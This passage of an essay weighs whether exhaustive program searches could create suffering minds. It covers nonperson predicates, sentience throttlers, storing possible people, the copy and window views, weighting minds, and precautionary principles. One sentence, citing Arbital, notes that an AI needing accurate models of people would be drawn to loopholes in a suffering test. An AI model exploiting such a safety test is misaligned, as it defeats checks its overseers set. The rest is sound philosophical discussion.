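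| Type of program | How the test recognises it |
|---|---|
| It has no loops and fewer than 50 instructions | reads the text |
| It stops within 50 steps | runs it for 50 steps |
| It repeats a short cycle that starts early | runs it for 50 steps |
| It follows a simple rule that people have proved | looks it up in a list |

Nobody seems to have measured what share of candidates such a list would clear, but the five-state Turing machines give some idea. Of the 21 possible values for the first entry in a machine's table, one stops the machine immediately and four make it move in one direction forever. A test that checked only that entry could clear 5/21 of the machines, about 24%, without running any of them.

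About 97% of the machines on the busy beaver collaboration's shortened list stopped early or fell into a loop. A strict test would clear fewer, because some loops are long or start late. Suppose, very roughly, that a test cleared 97% of all programs of up to 60 bits. It would still leave about 7 × 10^16 programs it couldn't judge, far too many for people to examine.

A test can clear a high share of programs and still be of little use, because most short programs do something trivial. They are easy to clear but unlikely to solve a hard task. If the test doesn't clear the shortest solution, the search moves on to longer programs, as it does when the step cap is too low. This is less dangerous than a low step cap alone, because every longer program must also pass the test before it runs. But the search may take far longer or find nothing.

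A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates* argued that complete safety would mean rejecting everything we can't analyse, which is nearly everything. The commenter suggested copying spam filters, which learn from messages people have already sorted to estimate the probability that a new one is spam. An imperfect filter could still help a search. If one in a trillion programs of up to 60 bits were harmful, there would be about 2.3 million harmful programs, and a filter that caught 99% of them would let about 23,000 through. If harmful programs were equally common at every length, stopping the search six or seven bits earlier would reduce the number of harmful programs run by about as much.

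Training a filter to detect suffering would require examples of programs known to suffer, and nobody has a collection of them. A filter trained only on programs we believe are harmless would learn to reject unfamiliar programs, whether or not they suffer, and nobody could measure how many harmful ones it caught.

Blind enumeration is easier to screen than a search that learns. According to Arbital, an AI that needs accurate models of people would be drawn towards any loophole in the test. Simulated evolution could have the same problem, because mind-like programs that passed the test would survive and multiply if they scored well. In a blind search, harmful programs could pass only by chance, and any that did would have no descendants.

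### Building limits on sentience into the design

*Averting suffering with sentience throttlers (proposal)*, which is unfinished, suggests changing systems instead of rejecting them. A sentience throttler is a technology that keeps a system from becoming sentient but leaves it intelligent enough to compete with other systems. The proposal describes a hypothetical procedure that takes a theory of sentience and a design for a mind, and returns a specification for a version that doesn't tend towards sentience. For example, given integrated information theory and a neural network, the procedure would return a way to reduce the network's integration.

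A throttler requires more knowledge than a nonperson predicate because it needs a theory of what to suppress. A nonperson predicate can be cautious and rely on a few cases in which we are sure nothing suffers. One commenter on the proposal thought calculating how much consciousness a computation has must be at least as hard as solving the problem of consciousness. The author agreed there was a trade-off, since integrated information theory is easy to turn into a program but not very interesting.

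No one knows whether every conscious program has an unconscious equivalent. Hertel shows that on his assumptions anyone could add consciousness to a word processor without changing its output, but he leaves the reverse as an open problem. If consciousness requires feedback, one way to remove it is to replace the program with an equivalent that has no feedback, as in the unfolding argument, but the replacement would be enormously larger.

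Throttling also works poorly for a blind search, because there is no design to adjust. The throttled version of a candidate is another program on the list. If it is longer than the original, as an unfolded network usually would be, a search that runs the smallest programs first will run the original first. The limit would have to be built into the language or the hardware, so it would apply to every program.

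### Storing possible people instead of deleting them

Arbital's article on mindcrime describes a less strict approach for an AI that helps people understand consciousness. The AI might create a small number of possible people in the process, but it would store them all instead of discarding them, and would try to make sure that they were happy or at least not suffering. Storage addresses only the harm of ending a life, not pain that a being has already felt, so preventing suffering matters as much as storing them.

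In one sense, an exhaustive search automatically stores every being its programs create. The programs are deterministic, so a program's text and a step count are enough to recreate any moment of its run. The search can generate the text again from the program's place on the list. Deleting a program therefore destroys no information, and anyone could bring back a being it created by repeating the search.

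If the search stops a program without saving its memory, the computer would have to start it again from the beginning, and any suffering along the way would happen again. With a cap of 1,000 steps, saving the memory takes at most 1,000 bits per program, or about 290 million terabytes for all programs of up to 60 bits together. If a test cleared 97% of the programs as harmless and the designer saved only the rest, the total would be about 9 million terabytes.

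Saving a being's memory doesn't continue its life unless someone later runs the program again. A commenter on an internet forum suggested moving such beings into a simulation that keeps running. Having to support them would also discourage an AI from creating them frivolously. After a blind search, though, nobody would know which saved programs were beings, or which of those had been suffering when the search stopped them, so restarting them could prolong some beings' pain.

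## How much a mind met once in a search would count

Suppose that, despite every safeguard, a search runs a program that suffers for 1,000 steps, then rejects the program's output and deletes the program. How bad this is depends on how intense the suffering was, how long it seemed to last, and whether running the program added any suffering to the world.

### Making a copy or looking through a window

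One commenter under *Computation Hazards* doubted that simulating people is the same as creating them. People usually think of a simulation as a copy, so simulating a being in pain adds to the pain in the world. The commenter preferred to think of it as a window. If the simulated being already exists somewhere in the multiverse, running the program only lets us see it, and refusing to run it does not reduce the being's pain.

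Another commenter defended the window view by arguing that a program and its input determine every step of the run, whether or not a computer carries it out. If some of those steps amount to pain, the pain already exists in the mathematics, and running the program only lets us observe it. The being couldn't tell whether a computer was running the program.

The window view requires that a program's pain be real even if nobody runs the program. This is a much stronger claim than that there is already a fact about what the program would do if someone ran it, which most people would accept. Max Tegmark makes a similarly strong claim in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), which treats our universe as one of many mathematical structures that all exist. He suggests that a complete description of our universe and its quantum branches might fit on a memory stick, and he thinks it would be absurd if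 the stick's existence affected whether that universe was real.

*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) objects that a string of bits means nothing without a language to read it in. In a suitable language, the single symbol 0 could describe any universe. That language would need a description in another language, and so on endlessly, unless something beyond the descriptions is real. Someone who holds the copy view could say that a physical computer running the program supplies what the description lacks.

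If the window view is true, nobody does wrong by what they simulate, whether they are running a search or simulating torture for fun. Trying to rescue simulated people would also be pointless. *The Relativity of Existence* (2012) describes Bob watching the inhabitants of a simulated world while Eric changes an event in it. If every version of that world exists anyway, Eric has only changed which one Bob sees. A programmer who ended a simulated famine would also not have helped the people who were starving.

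Bostrom raises a similar problem in *Quantity of Experience*, a paper about copied brains. If two brains are in exactly the same painful state, there could be two pains or one. Suppose there is only one. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, random processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Then nothing we do, not even sticking a needle in someone's finger, could add pain to the world. Bostrom concludes that there must be two pains.

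The same reasoning counts against the window view. If running the program is excusable because the pain exists elsewhere, then so is using the needle. This doesn't refute Tegmark's claim about what exists, but it is a good reason not to base decisions on that claim.

### Whether repeated runs add up

Anyone who holds the copy view has to decide what counts as another copy. In *consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), a message to the Everything List, an email group, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined two computers independently running the same conscious program. He thought they contributed twice as much experience as one. But if the second computer only copied the first one's memory after every step, he wasn't sure whether it added anything. A message the next day quotes the opposite view, that it matters only whether anyone runs the program, not how many times.

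The forum post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* gives a reason to ignore copies, which is that the number of physical copies may not be well defined. Bostrom discusses splitting a computer's thick wires lengthwise, step by step, until there are two computers. He argues that the second experience begins when an insulator separates the two halves, because each can then compute independently. On his account, duplicating a single logic gate adds no experience, but duplicating a large enough part of the circuit adds some, and the number of experiences need not be a whole number.

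Whether repeated runs count separately matters most when a search runs the same program many times. In the earlier example of Levin search, a ten-bit program starts again in every phase from 10 to 30 and completes its first 16 steps 17 times. If it suffers during those steps, there would be 17 pains on Bostrom's view, but someone who ignores copies would count one.

### Weighting minds by how hard they are to find

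Dai and Hal Finney, another member of the list, developed a way to give minds different weights while trying to explain why we find ourselves in an orderly universe. If short programs contribute most to reality, a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on should contribute a lot. Yet it eventually prints a number that encodes every state of your brain throughout your life. In *Information content of the brain* (1999), Finney estimated that such a program would be about 100 bits long and the number about 10^39 bits long.

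Dai's solution was to add the length of a second program, which locates the mind in the first program's output:

weight of a mind = 2^-(bits to make its world + bits to locate it there)

The counting program then gives your mind almost no weight, because locating the right number takes about 10^39 bits. The universal dovetailer has the same problem. *Re: Turing vs math* (1999) explains that locating one universe in its output takes a program at least as long as one that creates that universe directly. Strictly, a mind's weight is the sum over all pairs of programs that produce and locate it, but the shortest pair usually contributes most.

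If a search reaches a mind only as one particular 300-bit candidate, specifying which candidate it was takes up to 300 bits more than locating a mind running alone on the same computer. The mind in the search could therefore have up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) times less weight. Even if every 300-bit candidate contained a suffering mind, all of them together might count for no more than one such mind running alone.

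Under the full theory, the 300-bit program would give the mind some weight even if nobody in our universe ran it. If specifying our universe and locating the computer took another 10,000 bits, the search would increase that weight by only about one part in 2^10,000. So for minds with very short programs, the theory and the window view give almost the same result. People are different, because Finney's estimates imply that the shortest way to specify a person is probably through the universe that produced her.

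One objection is that being hard to find doesn't make pain hurt less. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, but that person's headache is no milder than it would be if they lived alone on the planet. Finney (1999) acknowledged that a mind doesn't "know" whether it is surrounded by noise. He argued that if we already give more weight to minds from short programs, we can reasonably give more weight to minds that are easy to locate. But he admitted that one could just as plausibly penalise long runtimes or large outputs. James Higgo (1999) replied that the noise made no difference.

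Finney's reply works only for someone who already accepts that program length affects how much a mind counts, and a functionalist has little reason to accept this. Finney himself noted in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999) that the approach conflicts with the usual assumption that a computer's material makes no difference. The weight each mind gets also depends on the choice of programming language. And we can't infer how much each observer's pain matters from a theory that predicts what observers are likely to see. Dai has since rejected the approach.

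Tomasik uses a similar weighting for a narrower purpose. With a contrived enough mapping, one can interpret the molecules in a wall as running almost any program, including one that suffers. The more complicated an interpretation is, the less he would care about it. This makes sense for the wall, because the mapping contains nearly all of the supposed mind. But a search actually runs its candidate programs, and an observer needs the 300 bits only to locate one of them, so Tomasik's reason for discounting the wall doesn't apply.

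Finney (2008) argued that, under this theory, a detailed recording of a brain's activity might have far more weight than the brain itself, because a recording lasts and so is easier to locate in time. If so, saving a mind as a detailed record of its program's run, instead of deleting it, could increase the weight of any pain in that run. Tomasik disagrees because he thinks representing a computation statically is not the same as performing it.

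### Pain, death and disposal

If running a program creates a being, someone running a search could wrong it by causing it pain, ending its life, or creating it only to throw it away. Each of these wrongs can occur without the others.

The harm of pain depends on how bad it feels and how long it lasts. Nothing done after the program stops, including deleting it, can reduce that harm.

The harm of ending a life depends on the future the being loses. For a deterministic program, that future is whatever would have happened if the computer had kept running it. A being whose program would have stopped one step later loses almost nothing, and one that would have spent another billion steps in pain is spared that pain. So even if Kaye is right that Solomonoff induction kills minds, we can't work out how much harm it does just by counting the minds it stops.

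The number of copies may also matter differently for death and for pain. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai imagines that all of humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies, and that the operators are running out of money. They can keep one copy for certain, or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing everything. The expected number of surviving copies is one in each case, so a utilitarian who counts copies should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, because extra copies seem to add little as long as one survives. That intuition is about survival, so it doesn't show that torturing 100 identical copies is no worse than torturing one.

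Suppose a being is content, has no idea of the future and would have stopped within a few steps anyway. Creating and deleting it causes no pain and takes almost nothing from it. Someone might still think it wrong to create a being as a mere by-product of a calculation. In a blind search, nobody intends to create the being or makes use of it, so any fault is closer to negligence and depends on what the designer knew. A limit on the number of steps would not reduce this wrong, because the being is equally disposable however long it runs.

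### Whether happy minds could make up for suffering ones

A search that runs suffering minds might run happy ones too. In the comments on *Computation Hazards*, one person argued that preventing the accidental creation of people in general would achieve nothing overall, and that we should prevent suffering people and encourage happy ones, since even a very short happy life is good. Another replied that there were probably fewer possible happy people than suffering ones.

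Suppose a search creates one million minds that suffer and two million that are happy, all with equal intensity and for the same length of time. A total utilitarian, who adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering, would count this as a good result and might even run the search for the sake of the happy minds. A suffering-focused view that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would count it as a net loss equal to the happiness of eight million such minds. On the strictest views, no amount of happiness in some minds can make up for suffering in others.

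Many people also believe we have a duty not to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery, but no duty to create a happy person. If they are right, the suffering minds are a reason not to run the search, but the happy ones are not a reason to run it.

We don't know the ratio of suffering minds to well-off ones that a search would produce. Suffering may be more common, even though blind enumeration doesn't select for either, because a being with needs can usually fail to meet them in more ways than it can meet them. Most temperatures, for example, are too hot or too cold for any given animal. If simple minds have needs like this, most of those in randomly chosen worlds would be badly off. This reasoning doesn't apply to the simplest minds if they have no needs.

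### Very small chances of very great harm

Even if short programs almost certainly can't suffer, a search runs so many that the expected harm can look large. The 60-bit search described earlier runs 2.3 × 10^18 of them. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that 1% of them suffer, each as badly as a person in pain for one second. The expected harm is then 23 million seconds of human pain, or almost nine months. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, adding ten bits to the maximum length would bring the expected harm back to about the same level.

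This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. The commenter who proposed the window view mentioned the example of an omnipotent sadist who will torture you forever unless you hand over $1,000. The commenter would refuse because the probability is so tiny. But the stranger can always threaten something worse, and if the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, multiplying the two still favours paying.

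Giving less probability to longer programs doesn't solve this. The six-state busy beaver champion still has a weight of about 10^-17, which is far too large to offset the length of its run. If there were any fixed chance that such a run contained suffering in proportion to its length, its expected harm would exceed that of everything people have ever done. Dai and Finney's weights avoid this result because minds in a longer run are harder to locate, but being harder to locate doesn't show that a mind's pain matters less.

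A real computer can run only a limited number of steps, so the expected harm can't grow without end. As on the graded view of suffering, a tiny chance that simple programs suffer is a reason to worry about computing in general and has little special relevance to exhaustive search.

One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But the result depends on how we divide up the risk. Suppose each program independently has a one in 10^20 chance of suffering. We could ignore that chance for every program in the search, yet the chance that at least one suffers is about 2.3%. The threshold has to apply to the whole search, or to all the searches together if someone plans a thousand.

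Another response is that the remote possibilities of suffering and happiness may cancel out. If we have no more reason to expect suffering than happiness in short programs, a total utilitarian can treat the two as balancing. On a suffering-focused view, the happiness wouldn't offset the suffering, so the same evidence gives more reason to worry about a blind search.

### Precaution without multiplying everything

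In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared that conscious machines could suffer in huge numbers before we understood what we had made. Whether the moratorium would cover exhaustive search depends on what counts as knowingly risking it. If a bare possibility is enough, the ban would cover nearly all computing. If some positive evidence is required, a project to evolve animals that learn from injury is much more likely to be covered than a list of 60-bit programs.

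In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that precautions should be proportionate to the risk. He reserves them for "sentience candidates", systems for which there is enough evidence to make sentience a realistic possibility and to work out what might harm them. Panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, would decide which precautions are proportionate. On this approach, a remote possibility doesn't justify precautions merely because we can multiply it by a huge number of programs.

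A typical 60-bit program would not qualify as a candidate for sentience, because we have no evidence that it feels anything and no idea what would be good or bad for it, though this may be partly because nobody has looked. Birch has a separate category for systems that don't yet qualify but might after further research, and some small programs that run for a very long time could belong there.

Some precautions take so little effort that even a weak case would justify them. For example, a designer who knows roughly how long the solution will run can lower the step cap, which makes the search both faster and safer. Banning exhaustive search would need much stronger evidence, because a ban would have prevented the proof of the fifth busy beaver number.
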